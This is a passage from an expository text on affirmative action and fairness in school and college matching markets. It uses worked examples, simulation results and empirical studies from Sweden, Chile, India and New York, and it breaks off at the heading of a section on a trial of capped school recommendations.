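Every student had their first choice before the cap, so no policy could have helped them. The cap made things worse on both measures. The average rank of the school that students got went from 1 to 1.67, and a gap opened between the groups, with an average of 1.5 for the majority and 2 for the minority. East, which had only majority students, now has one student from each group. The cap therefore made the schools more mixed, and a district that looked only at enrolment figures would think that the policy had worked.

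Caps can also leave seats empty. In *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013) mention a parent in Louisville, Kentucky, who sued the school district because a racial quota had kept a child out of a school with plenty of room.

### What caps and reserves guarantee

With the cap in place, the bad outcome in this example is the only stable matching, so any procedure that produces stable matchings would reach it. Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proves that in some markets affirmative action hurts every minority student under every such procedure. His example for caps, like this one, has a single minority student. He also shows that affirmative action can hurt every minority student under top trading cycles, an alternative in which students trade their priorities at different schools.

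These procedures fail a low standard. Pápai (2023), in *UTMD Lecture 1*, explains that Kojima's condition, minimal responsiveness, requires only that a stronger policy make at least one minority student better off if it affects any of them. The condition sets no requirement for how the policy affects majority students.

Hafalir and colleagues compare each cap with the equivalent reserve. If a school with 50 seats may admit at most 40 majority students, the equivalent reserve is 10 seats. They prove in their first theorem that if a matching is stable under the caps, either it is also stable under the equivalent reserves or some matching that is stable under the reserves is a Pareto improvement on it, meaning that at least one student is better off and no student in either group is worse off. It follows that when students make the proposals, deferred acceptance gives every student at least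 as good a place with reserves as with caps.

The proof works by filling empty seats. If a matching is stable under the caps but not under the reserves, some school must have an empty seat that a majority student wants. The school gives that seat to one of the students who prefer it to their current place, which may free a seat elsewhere. Each step makes at least one student better off and nobody worse off, so the process must end.

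The comparison assumes that students propose. In the three-student example, the capped outcome is also stable under the reserve, and deferred acceptance would reach it if the schools proposed instead. East would offer its reserved seat to Oli and its other seat to Max, while West would offer its seat to Nora. Each student would receive only one offer and accept it.

Caps and reserves lead to the same matching if, under the reserves, every school admits at least as many minority students as it has reserved seats, because the cap then excludes nobody whom the reserve would let in. Liu (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, proves that the outcomes are identical if competition for places, as the paper defines it, is strong enough, or if there are enough schools.

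Hafalir and colleagues' second theorem compares reserves with having no policy, and it covers only minority students. When students propose, reserves can't make every minority student worse off, the way the cap did in Oli's case. But they can hurt some minority students without helping any.

Hafalir and colleagues give an example with three schools, here called Ash, Birch and Cedar, each with one seat. Paul belongs to the majority, Quinn and Rita belong to the minority, and every school ranks them in the order Paul, Quinn, Rita.

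| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Ash | Cedar | Birch |
| Quinn | Cedar | Ash | Birch |
| Rita | Ash | Birch | Cedar |

Without reserves, Paul gets Ash, Quinn gets Cedar and Rita gets Birch. If Ash reserves its seat, it initially accepts Rita and rejects Paul. Paul applies to Cedar, which ranks him above Quinn and rejects Quinn. Quinn applies to Ash, which ranks Quinn above Rita, so Rita still ends up at Birch. Paul and Quinn each get their second choice instead of their first.

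The reserve closed the gap in average rank between the groups, but only by making two students worse off. Before the reserve, Paul had his first choice and the minority students' average rank was 1.5. With it, everyone has their second choice.

Reserving more seats would have prevented the harm to Quinn. If all three schools reserve their seats, Quinn and Rita both get their first choice and Paul gets his third. Hafalir and colleagues prove that reserves leave every minority student at least as well off if each school reserves at least as many seats as it would give to minority students without a policy. If each school reserves no more than that number, the original matching remains stable and no minority student is worse off. The problem arises when some schools reserve more than that number and others reserve fewer. In the example, Ash reserved a seat although it had no minority student,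 while Cedar had one and reserved nothing.

A district can't safely run the match once without reserves and then use the result to set them, because families could manipulate the first run. Hafalir and colleagues suggest using past data instead, but the guarantee may then fail if applications change from year to year.

### How often caps did harm in simulations

To find out how common these problems are, Hafalir and colleagues simulated 1,000 students, 20% of them from the minority, applying to 20 schools with 50 seats each. Each school capped majority students at 40 or reserved 10 seats for the minority. The researchers varied how much students agreed about the schools and how much schools agreed about the students, and ran each combination 100 times.

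Caps were supposed to help minority students, but about 20% of them did worse with caps than with no policy when there was little agreement among students about schools or among schools about students. With no agreement at all, 27% of minority students and 52% of majority students did better with reserves than with caps, and by the first theorem nobody did worse. Compared with no policy, reserves helped about 50 times as many minority students as they hurt.

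These caps limited each of the 20 schools to 40 majority students, leaving exactly 800 places for 800 majority students. Every school therefore had to admit exactly 40 majority and 10 minority students, whatever anyone preferred. Hafalir and colleagues report that the overall pattern was the same when there were more seats than students.

In these first simulations, the two groups also had the same preferences and the same chances of admission, so there was little inequality for either policy to correct. When Hafalir and colleagues lowered the minority students' average priority by up to two standard deviations, both policies helped minority students more, and the advantage of reserves over caps shrank. This is probably because minority students with low priority are more likely to need the reserved seats, so fewer seats go unclaimed.

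### Stronger and weaker priority boosts

Kojima's second theorem extends the problem to policies that raise minority students in schools' rankings. Under any procedure that always produces stable matchings, a stronger boost can leave some minority students worse off and none better off. The example with Paul, Quinn and Rita shows this too, since reserving Ash's only seat has the same effect as ranking both minority students above Paul.

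With two groups, raising minority students' scores and lowering majority students' scores by the same amount produce the same rankings, as in the earlier college example. Kojima's second theorem therefore also applies to interventions that only penalise the majority. Even a penalty that corrects a real bias in the scores can start a chain of rejections that ends with a minority student losing a place.

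*School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments* (Kitahara and Okumura, 2026) avoids this by relaxing stability. Each school has an original ranking, based on exam scores for example, and an adjusted ranking that includes the boosts. A school cannot turn away a student who prefers it to their assigned school while admitting someone lower in both rankings. If the rankings disagree about two students, the school may admit either.

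The procedure first runs deferred acceptance with the adjusted rankings. It then finalises the places of students at schools that never rejected anyone, removes those students and schools, and runs deferred acceptance again for the rest. Before each new run, it deletes a school from a student's list if, under both rankings, admitting that student would wrong someone whose place is already final.

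With the boost at Ash, the first run gives Cedar to Paul, Ash to Quinn and Birch to Rita, as before. Birch never rejected anyone, so Rita's place there is final. She would prefer Ash, but Ash's original ranking puts Paul above her, so the procedure can still give him the seat. In the second run, Paul gets Ash and Quinn gets Cedar, which are their first choices, so the harm from the boost is gone.

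Kitahara and Okumura call one adjustment stronger than another if it reverses the original ranking of every pair of students whose ranking the other reverses. They prove that switching from the stronger adjustment to the weaker one is never a Pareto improvement for any group that includes every student the stronger one moves up. Usually only minority students get bonus points, so the minority as a whole is such a group, and a stronger boost can't make some minority students worse off without making others better off.

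The theorem does not guarantee that any minority student will gain. In the example, the final matching is the same as with no boost, which satisfies the theorem because nobody is worse off. The theorem also does not limit losses among majority students or establish whether the average student does better.

Raising the bonus for minority students always strengthens the adjustment if they all get the same bonus, but may not if their bonuses differ. Suppose two minority students have scores of 10 and 11. With bonuses of 3 and 1, the first student leads by 13 to 12. With larger bonuses of 4 and 5, the second leads by 16 to 14, which restores the original order that the smaller bonuses had reversed.

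### Reserved seats in a Swedish municipality

Kessel and Olme (2018), in *School Choice Priority Structures and School Segregation*, studied children starting primary school in Botkyrka, a municipality near Stockholm, between 2011 and 2014. About 1,000 children start each year, and 56% of the municipality's residents have a foreign background. Kessel and Olme estimated what parents valued from their rankings of schools, simulated cohorts of children with preferences like these, and assigned them to schools using a version of deferred acceptance.

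One study compared three ways of deciding who gets into a school with too many applicants. The first favoured children who lived nearby, and the second used a lottery. The third reserved seats for groups defined by parental education and foreign background, in proportion to each group's share of the cohort, and favoured nearby children within each group.

Segregation was lowest with reserved seats. Kessel and Olme measured it with the Duncan index, which is

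½ × Σ |school's share of all students in one group − school's share of all students in the other group|,

where the sum runs over all schools. The index is 0 if every school has the same mix and 1 if no school has students from both groups. In the example with Max, Nora and Oli, the cap lowers it from 1 to 0.5. In Botkyrka, on a scale of 0 to 100, reserved seats lowered the index by about 4 points for foreign background and 2 points for parental education.

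Whether reserved seats improve both fairness and efficiency depends on the system they replace. With priority for nearby children, 83% of children got their first choice and the average distance to school was 957 metres. Reserved seats lowered that share by less than 1 percentage point and increased the average distance by 40 metres, so efficiency fell slightly. The lottery did worse than reserved seats on both measures. A district that already used a lottery could therefore have improved both fairness and efficiency by switching to reserved seats, but Botkyrka gave priority to children living nearby and those with siblings at the school.

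The extra distance may not have made families worse off, because it came from children getting into preferred schools further away. But highly educated families with a Swedish background were clearly worse off with reserved seats than when schools favoured nearby children. Reserved seats were better for less educated families with a Swedish background and for highly educated families with a foreign background. Botkyrka had many spare places, which probably kept the losses small.

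### Reserved seats in Chile

Chile requires schools to reserve 15% of their seats for socially disadvantaged students, and otherwise relies mainly on lotteries to choose between applicants. In *Segregation and affirmative action in school choice*, Escobar and Huerta (2024) reran the match with reserves from 0% to 100%, using real 2019 pre-kindergarten applications from three cities. They assumed families would submit the same lists whatever the reserve.

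The legal reserve of 15% made little difference, probably because disadvantaged students made up 37% to 44% of applicants and many schools would have given them more than 15% of seats anyway. Segregation was lowest when the reserve was close to the disadvantaged students' share of applicants. The table compares no reserve with a reserve equal to that share.

| City and reserve | Duncan index | First choice, all students | First choice, disadvantaged | First choice, others | Fourth choice or worse |
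|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valparaíso, 0% | 0.316 | 67.2% | 71.7% | 63.7% | 7.3% |
| Valparaíso, 44% | 0.247 | 68.2% | 78.9% | 59.9% | 7.6% |
| Concepción, 0% | 0.353 | 62.2% | 67.8% | 58.1% | 11.4% |
| Concepción, 43% | 0.264 | 63.8% | 76.7% | 54.1% | 11.5% |
| Santiago, 0% | 0.312 | 61.9% | 70.9% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Santiago, 37% | 0.246 | 63.0% | 77.8% | 54.1% | 12.5% |

In all three cities, the larger reserve improved measures of both fairness and efficiency. It lowered segregation by more than a fifth and gave more students their first choice. The share of students who could have gained by swapping places with someone else also fell, from 7.8% to 6.7% in Valparaíso.

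More students also got their fourth choice or worse, and in Valparaíso the share with no place rose from 9.5% to 9.8%. Among the city's 6,819 applicants, about 70 more got their first choice, 19 more got their fourth or worse, and 24 more got no place. Whether the average result improved depends on how bad it is to have no place.

Escobar and Huerta report results for four reserve sizes in each city: 15%, the disadvantaged share, 75% and 100%. Compared with no reserve, six of these 12 settings both lowered segregation and gave more students their first choice. In three of the six, at least one of these gains was tiny. The other three are the ones in the table, where the reserve equals the disadvantaged share. At 75%, segregation in Valparaíso and Concepción was close to its level with no reserve, and in Santiago it was higher, because disadvantaged students became overrepresented at popular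 schools.

If the equity gap is instead the difference between the groups' chances of getting their first choice, none of the 12 settings is a joint improvement. Disadvantaged students were already ahead on this measure without a reserve, and every reserve increased their lead. In Valparaíso, the lead grew from 8 percentage points to 19 at the 44% reserve.

However, disadvantaged students got their first choice more often partly because fewer of them applied to popular schools. A child whose family lists an undersubscribed school first will almost certainly get it, even if the school is worse than the popular ones. Escobar and Huerta found that disadvantaged students tended to live further from popular schools, and that students at more popular schools tended to get higher test scores. A group can therefore have a high first-choice rate and still have poor access to good schools.

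The same difference in applications helps explain the efficiency gain. In Escobar and Huerta's model, other students list more of the popular schools than disadvantaged students do. When popular schools have few seats, a student who barely gets into one may have been rejected by several schools she ranked higher. If a reserve gives her seat to a disadvantaged student, that student is more likely to have ranked the school first. More students then get their first choice, but the displaced student may end up at a school far down her list.

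The effect reverses when popular schools have enough seats for most of the students who want them. Most students then get their first choice, so a displaced student is likely to push someone else out of theirs, and that student may displace another. Escobar and Huerta prove that in this case larger reserves reduce the number of students who get their first choice. They also give an example in which the two groups prefer different popular schools and a reserve reduces that number however scarce the seats are.

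### What efficiency adjustments cannot fix

Reserves make some students worse off, so a district might prefer to start from deferred acceptance and allow only changes that hurt nobody. Kitahara and Okumura's procedure is one of a family of efficiency adjustments that do this. *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such adjustments can leave segregation unchanged.

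Their theorem applies when students fall into tiers and every school ranks everyone in a higher tier above everyone in a lower one. If a rule then leaves each student at least as well off as deferred acceptance does, each school admits the same number of students from each tier under both. This is because students can trade places only within their own tier. For students from different tiers to trade, someone in a higher tier would have to want a seat held by someone in a lower tier, but the school would already have given the higher-tier student that seat.

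Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with eight students and four schools, three of which admit students from only one tier. Trades that hurt nobody improve the average rank from 2.25 to 1.75 but leave the same three schools segregated. Another matching has an average rank of 1.625 and only one segregated school, but it moves one student from second choice to third and overrides some of the schools' rankings.

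A rule that hurts nobody can also miss large efficiency gains. In another of their examples, six students apply to six schools with one seat each. Deferred acceptance gives one student his first choice, another her second, and so on, down to the last student, who gets his sixth. No change can help anyone without hurting someone else. But if the student with his first choice took his second, the other five could all have their first choices, and the sum of the ranks would fall from 21 to 7.

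The total rank in this example is three times the lowest possible. Ortega and colleagues prove that with *n* equally large schools, an efficiency adjustment that exhausts all Pareto improvements can, in the worst case, produce an average rank up to *n*/2 times the best achievable. The same bound applies to the worst-off student's rank. Large differences also occur in practice. In Budapest's high-school match, deferred acceptance gave the worst-off student their 13th choice, and a leading efficiency adjustment did no better. A rule that minimised the average rank would have given the worst-off student their 6th choice.

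The result about segregation depends on strict tiers, which some real systems have. Singapore's primary schools rank citizens above permanent residents and permanent residents above international students. Chile's lotteries do not create such tiers, so the result does not rule out changes there that reduce segregation without hurting anyone.

### Rules that refer to race

The US Supreme Court has limited which groups American schools can use in such policies. In 2007, it struck down race-based assignment plans for public schools in Seattle and Louisville. In June 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

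After the 2023 ruling, a college that receives federal money generally can't raise or lower an applicant's score because of race. Replacing a bonus for one racial group with a penalty on another would raise the same problem, because the majority opinion treats an advantage for some applicants as a disadvantage for the rest. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if they treat it as evidence about that individual. The ruling did not forbid preferences based on family income or other social disadvantage, like those in Chile.

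Therefore, if a college in World 1 found that its test overstated one racial group's merit by 20 points, it could not subtract 20 points from that group's scores. It would need a better test or other evidence of merit, such as the detailed measures that Isley and colleagues took from applications.

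## Several colleges ranking the same applicants

Suppose the eight applicants in World 1 can apply to two colleges, Alder and Beech, with two seats each. All eight prefer Alder. Both colleges rank applicants by the same scores, which coaching has inflated by 20 points for group A. A central office works down the list from the highest score and gives each applicant their preferred college among those with seats left. An applicant from group B can now lose out either by getting no seat or by getting one at Beech instead of Alder.

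### A fair share of the seats, but not of the popular ones

The office could require that half of all admitted applicants come from each group, or it could require this at each college separately.

| Rule | Scores at Alder | Scores at Beech | First choices, A and B | Total true merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 110 (A), 100 (A) | 90 (A), 85 (B) | 2 and 0 | 325 |
| Half from each group overall | 110 (A), 100 (A) | 85 (B), 75 (B) | 2 and 0 | 330 |
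| Half from each group at each college | 110 (A), 85 (B) | 100 (A), 75 (B) | 1 and 1 | 330 |

The overall rule corrects who gets in, but the office still assigns seats in order of score, so the inflated scores determine who goes to Alder. The rule for each college admits the same four people and changes only where they go, so total merit is the same. In World 1, this rule improves on the baseline in both merit and first choices.

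This assumes that an applicant's merit counts equally at both colleges. If each unit of merit produces twice as much at Alder, the three totals in World 1 become 495, 500 and 505, so the rule for each college gives the highest total. In World 2, where the scores are accurate, the totals become 595, 580 and 565, so the rule for each college lowers the total by twice as much as the overall rule does.

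Celis and colleagues analyse a large version of this problem, with any number of colleges that all rank applicants in the same order. The score of a disadvantaged applicant is β times their true merit, where β is at most 1. When merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the groups are equally large and half of all applicants get in, the disadvantaged group's admission rate is β times the other group's. Its rate of first choices is at most β times the other group's. Total merit, as a fraction of the highest possible, is

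2/3 + 4β ÷ [3(1 + β)²].

At β = 0.5, disadvantaged applicants get in half as often as others, yet total merit is only 3.7% below the maximum. Even as β approaches zero, total merit is at most a third below the maximum. In this model, a fairness rule can close a large gap in admission rates but raise efficiency only a little unless the bias is severe.

The remedy is to divide every college's seats between the groups in proportion to their size and then run a separate match within each group. As with equal admission rates at a single college, the office doesn't need to know β. Celis and colleagues prove that both groups then have exactly the same admission rate, and that total merit and the ratio of first-choice rates approach their ideal values as the market grows. The proof holds for any distribution of merit and preferences, as long as both groups share it and each applicant's merit and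 preferences are independent of everyone else's.

The required market size depends on the number of colleges. With *p* equally large colleges and *K* seats in total, the possible shortfall in the ratio of first-choice rates shrinks roughly in line with *p*² ÷ √*K*. For five colleges with 100 seats each, that expression is above 1, so the theorem gives no useful information about first choices and the evidence has to come from simulations.

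One simulation used scores from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam and the 33 most competitive programmes. It compared how often students got their first choice, by gender and by official birth category. With proportional seats in each programme, the lower group's rate was at least 90% of the other group's. With proportional seats only overall, it was at most 50%. The students' real preferences were not public, so Celis and colleagues generated them from a common ranking with random variation. The data also contain no measure of true merit, so this test can't show whether the rule selected better students.

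Directly equalising the share of each group that gets its first choice can lower the average merit of admitted applicants. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, with merit spread evenly from 0 to 100, and two colleges have 500 seats each. In both groups, 75% prefer the same college. If each college fills its seats from the people who ranked it first, half from each group, the popular college takes the best 500 of 1,500, with an average merit of about 83. The other college has to take all 500 of its applicants, whose average is 50. Overall merit averages 67, compared with 75 for the best 1,000 applicants, even when the scores are accurate.

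Celis and colleagues also varied the fraction of each group's proportional seats that colleges reserved, leaving the rest open to everyone. They used 1,000 applicants, five colleges of 100 seats and β = 0.75. Fairness in first choices began to improve once the fraction passed 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the distribution of merit. Smaller reserves had no effect because the colleges already admitted that many disadvantaged applicants. Merit began to rise only at about 0.6 when it followed a power law, and at about 0.8 when it followed a bell curve. If the fraction rose from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, roughly four of the ten settings would improve both fairness and merit under the power law, and roughly two would under the bell curve.

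### When colleges disagree about an applicant

Colleges often rank the same applicants differently, and how much their rankings differ can depend on the applicant's group. *Efficiency and Fairness in Matching Problems*, a doctoral thesis (Castera, 2024), gives the example of American PhD programmes that judge some foreign applicants on test scores, without interviews, because travel costs too much. The programmes therefore rank these applicants similarly, but disagree more about local applicants, whom they also judge on interviews, reference letters and other activities.

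Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study how this difference affects a stable matching. They measure efficiency by the share of applicants who get their first choice, and inequality by the gap between groups in the share who get no place. They assume that there are fewer seats than applicants and that every applicant prefers any college to none.

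In a simple case, two colleges each have seats for a quarter of the applicants. The applicants form two equally large groups, and in each group half prefer one college and half prefer the other. At both colleges, each group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so neither college favours a group. A group's agreement is the fraction of its members who get the same score at both colleges. The other members get two unrelated scores.

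The cutoff is the lowest score that a college admits. Both colleges have the same cutoff here, so let *t* be the fraction of scores below it. Anyone's chance of getting their first choice is 1 − *t*. An applicant with the same score at both colleges misses both with probability *t*, but an applicant with two unrelated scores misses both with probability *t*², which is smaller. Half of the applicants must end up without a place, so if *a* is the average agreement of the two groups, the cutoff satisfies

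*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *t*² = 1/2.

| Agreement, groups 1 and 2 | Cutoff | First choice, each group | No place, group 1 | No place, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 70.7 | 29.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 61.8 | 38.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 61.8 | 38.2% | 55.9% | 44.1% | 11.8 points |
| 1 and 0 | 61.8 | 38.2% | 61.8% | 38.2% | 23.6 points |
| 1 and 1 | 50.0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

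Suppose the colleges at first rank all applicants independently, then come to agree completely about group 1. If the cutoff stayed at 70.7, both colleges would reject more members of group 1, and about a fifth of all seats would be empty. The colleges therefore lower their cutoffs to 61.8, which gives more people in both groups their first choice. But a member of group 1 who is rejected by one college is now always rejected by the other, while a member of group 2 still has an independent second chance, at a lower cutoff than before. The share of group 1 without a place rises from 50% to 61.8%, although neither college ranks group 1 below group 2.

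Castera and colleagues prove that when two colleges agree more about how to rank one group of applicants, more people in every group get their first choice. More of that group also end up without a place, while fewer people in every other group do. These results hold for any two colleges, whether or not the groups' scores have the same distribution.

Greater agreement about the group with fewer unplaced members therefore improves both measures until the gap closes. In the example, if the colleges already agree completely about group 1, more agreement about group 2 raises the share of first choices and narrows the gap. When they agree completely about both groups, first choices reach 50%, up from 38.2%, and the gap falls from 23.6 points to zero. The group that is ahead loses places, as it would under a penalty, and its share without a place rises from 38.2% to 50%. But more of its members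 also get their first choice, which would not happen under a penalty.

With more than two colleges, the theorems require every cutoff to fall as agreement rises. This always happens if the colleges are equally large and applicants' preferences are evenly spread. Castera and colleagues tested 324 other combinations of settings with three colleges, and in 38 of them one cutoff rose slightly when agreement was already high. These exceptions involved a college with many seats and little demand. The paper does not examine how agreement affects the colleges, so the efficiency gains it reports are for applicants and may not raise the merit of those admitted.

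### The same efficiency with different gaps

The three middle rows of the table have the same cutoff and the same share of first choices, but the gap ranges from zero to 23.6 points. The cutoff depends on the average agreement across the two groups, while the gap also depends on how that agreement is divided between them. Castera and colleagues prove more generally that, except in the extreme cases of least and greatest agreement, infinitely many combinations of agreement levels give the same efficiency. Moving between these combinations means raising agreement about one group while lowering it about another.

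A researcher therefore couldn't infer the gap from only the number of people who got their first choice. A large gap also doesn't show that the market is less fair because it is more efficient, since another market with the same efficiency may have no gap at all.

In the thesis, Castera goes further and concludes that there is no trade-off between efficiency and fairness when each college's ranking is fair. A ranking is fair in this sense if every group has the same distribution of scores at that college. The main proofs cover two colleges with too few seats for everyone. Efficiency rises when the colleges agree more about any group, so it is highest when they agree completely about everybody. Agreement is then the same for all groups, which means there is no gap between them if the rankings are fair.

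This result concerns the best point the market could reach. Individual steps towards that point may not help both aims. For example, going from no agreement to complete agreement about group 1 alone opens a gap of 23.6 points.

The trade-off can also return when the rankings are unfair. Castera and colleagues give an example in which two groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 and 0.2. If the colleges agree completely about the applicants in both groups and have places for half of them, 54% of the lower-scoring group and 46% of the higher-scoring group get no place. To close that gap by changing only how much they agree, the colleges would have to disagree more about the lower-scoring group. That would give its members more second chances, but fewer applicants would get their first choice.

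Fair rankings in this sense aren't necessarily accurate. Colleges could produce them by ranking applicants only against others in their own group, as the American job-referral system did. That would remove the bias in World 1 but misstate merit in World 2, and Castera's efficiency measure would not distinguish between the two cases.

### Bias and disagreement together

Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, combine the two problems. Each applicant has two independent qualities, *x* and *y*, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. In the main model everyone prefers college 1, which looks only at *x*. College 2 looks at

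γ*x* + (1 − γ)*y*,

so γ sets how far the colleges agree and is the same for both groups. Both colleges multiply the scores of disadvantaged applicants by β. Representation is the disadvantaged group's admission rate divided by the advantaged group's rate.

Let *c* be the number of seats at each college as a fraction of one group's size. Kumar and Vishnoi prove that representation rises with β, and that it never falls as γ rises if *c* is below 1/2 and β is at least 1 − *c*. At low values of γ, small changes in agreement have no effect. With *c* = 0.2, their formulas give these results:

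| β | γ | Disadvantaged admitted | Advantaged admitted | Representation | Share of the level at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.40 | 9.9% | 30.1% | 0.33 | 64% |
| 0.85 | 0.64 | 11.6% | 28.4% | 0.41 | 80% |
| 0.911 | 0.40 | 14.2% | 25.8% | 0.55 | 80% |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 26.5% | 0.51 | 100% |

Agreement helps the disadvantaged group because college 1 takes the top scorers, most of them advantaged, before college 2 chooses. At γ = 1, no top scorers are left, so college 2 chooses from a lower range of scores, where bias has pushed many disadvantaged applicants. It admits 10.8% of the disadvantaged group and 9.2% of the advantaged group. At γ = 0.4, many applicants whom college 1 rejected have high scores at college 2. Bias caps disadvantaged applicants' scores at 0.85, so only advantaged applicants can have the highest scores, and college 2 admits 7.2% of the disadvantaged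 group and 12.8% of the advantaged group.

Kumar and Vishnoi use the model to plan interventions. Starting from β = 0.85 and γ = 0.4, they look for the smallest changes that bring representation to 80% of its level under full agreement. Raising γ alone to 0.640 or β alone to 0.911 reaches the target, as do some combinations of smaller increases in both.

However, the increase in β helps disadvantaged applicants more than the increase in γ. It brings representation to 0.55, which is more than full agreement could achieve without reducing the bias, while the increase in γ brings it to only 0.41. The target is a percentage of what full agreement would achieve at the *same* level of bias, so reducing the bias also raises the representation needed to meet it. A policymaker who cares about admission rates should therefore set a target for representation itself.

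The benefits of agreement also depend on the bias being moderate. When β is below 1 − *c*, college 1 admits nobody from the disadvantaged group, and more agreement can then reduce that group's representation.

### Which of these could someone change?

A central admissions office can reserve seats at each college. Kumar and Vishnoi note that proportional reserves would bring representation to exactly 1, whatever the levels of bias and agreement. India's engineering institutes already have quotas for disadvantaged groups.

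A school district that uses lotteries can also control agreement. If each school runs its own lottery, a student's chances at different schools are unrelated (the first row of the agreement table), while a single lottery for all schools makes agreement complete (the last row). Castera and colleagues prove that, when their condition on cutoffs holds, more closely related lotteries never reduce the number of students who get their first choice. A district could also use different degrees of agreement for different groups to narrow a gap. Castera and colleagues assume that students list every school, but they cite earlier work by Arnosti showing that when students list only some schools, a single lottery leaves more of them without a place.

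Outside lotteries, it is much harder to change agreement alone. Kumar and Vishnoi suggest common score sheets, shared guidelines and standardised models to increase agreement, and anonymised scoring and structured rubrics to reduce bias. A new common test might do both to some extent, and it might also make scores more accurate for one group than another. The theorems about agreement hold each college's distribution of scores fixed, so they compare markets that differ only in agreement and don't predict the full effect of introducing such a test. The comparison of markets with equal efficiency but different gaps has the same limit, since no admissions office can raise agreement about one group and lower it about another by exactly the right amounts.

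In Kumar and Vishnoi's model, γ also determines how college 2 measures merit. Raising γ makes the college put less weight on *y*, which may be the quality that makes an applicant suitable for that college. Because the measure changes with the policy, comparing total merit before and after does not show whether efficiency has improved.

To plan any of these changes, a college would need to know how biased its scores are. Kumar and Vishnoi propose estimating β from college 1's cutoff, *s*, with the formula

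β = *s* ÷ (2 − *c* − *s*).

If *c* is 0.2 and the cutoff is about 0.827, the estimate is 0.85. But the formula assumes that both groups have the same true merit, so we can't use it to distinguish World 1 from World 2.

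## New York high schools and online dating: recommendations that avoid crowding

Most of the interventions described so far change how a school, employer or dispatcher ranks people, or how many places it sets aside. A city or website can instead change where people apply, by recommending schools, jobs or partners they might have overlooked. But if it points everyone to the same few options, those options turn most people away while good alternatives go unused.

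### Ten students and three schools

Suppose ten students are due to attend a weak school, and three better schools have spare places: four at Elm, three at Fir and three at Oak. Six of the students live in the centre and can reach all three. The other four live at the edge of the city and can reach only Elm. Each student applies to one of the better schools and attends the weak school if not admitted. A school with too many applicants holds a lottery.

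| What the city recommends | Applicants at Elm, Fir and Oak | Students placed | Centre students placed | Edge students placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm, to everyone | 10, 0 and 0 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| Every school within reach | 6, 2 and 2 | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| Elm to the edge, Fir and Oak to the centre | 4, 3 and 3 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Elm may well be the best of the three schools, so recommending it could be good advice for any one student. But when all ten follow the advice, Elm turns six away while Fir and Oak have six empty places. Recommending every school within reach places four more students but opens a gap of 22 percentage points, because students from the edge compete at Elm with students who had other options. The third row is a joint improvement on the second because it places two more students and closes the gap.

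Recommendation software often produces results like those in the first two rows because it treats each person separately. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) ranks vacancies independently for each job seeker and acknowledges that this may send many people to the same vacancy. To avoid that, the software would have to solve one assignment problem for everybody, with limits on how often it can recommend each vacancy. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for short-term work, warns that software tuned to maximise clicks or saved favourites can cause crowding and waste supply.

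### How New York capped its recommendations

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes work with New York City's school system on recommendations that avoid crowding. The city's students choose from over 900 high-school programmes. The researchers counted a school as high-performing if at least 95% of its students graduated within four years and it met thresholds for college readiness and safety.

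Researchers identified 240 New York City middle schools that sent fewer than 15% of their students to high-performing high schools. They taught 33.6% of the students entering high school but supplied only 11.5% of those at high-performing schools. Their students were also poorer than average, with 83% qualifying for free or reduced-price meals, compared with 73% across the city. Yet more than half of these students were almost certain to get into at least one suitable programme within 45 minutes of home if they applied.

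The city already tells each applicant whether their chance at a programme is High (at least 99%), Medium or Low (under 1%). Earlier projects had given everyone at a middle school the same list of good programmes nearby. In a simulation using the 2024–25 applications, with one student in five following the advice, such lists led 41 of 56 programmes to reject more than half of the students sent to them. Recommending only programmes where the student's chance was High reduced this to five. Some crowding remained because a chance rated High is only sure to stay High if everyone else applies as before.

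Chiang and colleagues therefore capped the number of students to whom the city would recommend each programme. They found the caps by trial and error on the previous year's applications:

1. Start with caps high enough for every eligible student to receive a recommendation.
2. Simulate the match, assuming that a fixed share of the students who get recommendations put one of them at the top of their list.
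3. Lower a programme's cap if it no longer admits the target share of applicants with a High chance.
4. Repeat until every programme meets the target.

The software then shares out the recommendations to maximise the sum of the square roots of the number each student receives. A student's first recommendation adds the most to this sum. In the ten-student example, caps equal to the spare places allow ten recommendations. Giving one to each student scores 10. Giving all ten to the centre students, so that four get two each and two get one each, scores only 4 × 1.41 + 2 = 7.7. This would also leave the edge students with no recommendations and place only six people.

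The simulations compared three methods, under two assumptions about how many students follow a recommendation.

| Share who follow | Method | Students with a recommendation | Acceptance rate | Students placed in a recommended programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No caps | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| 20% | Caps only | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| 20% | Caps and square root | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| 50% | No caps | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
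| 50% | Caps only | 4,608 | 92% | 2,130 |
| 50% | Caps and square root | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

When 20% of students followed the advice, the full method placed 9% more of them than uncapped recommendations did. It also helped students with few options the most. The acceptance rate rose from 51.6% to 76.2% for students with only one eligible programme, and from 91.3% to 95.8% for those with five or more, halving the gap between the two groups. The rates exclude students who received no recommendation, so part of this change came from not sending students to programmes that would have rejected them.

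When 50% followed the advice, the full method placed 3% fewer students than uncapped recommendations, so it no longer improved both fairness and efficiency, but it did spare many students a rejection. This also mattered to the school system because rejecting students who had been told their chance was High would undermine trust in its estimates.

### What happened in the trial

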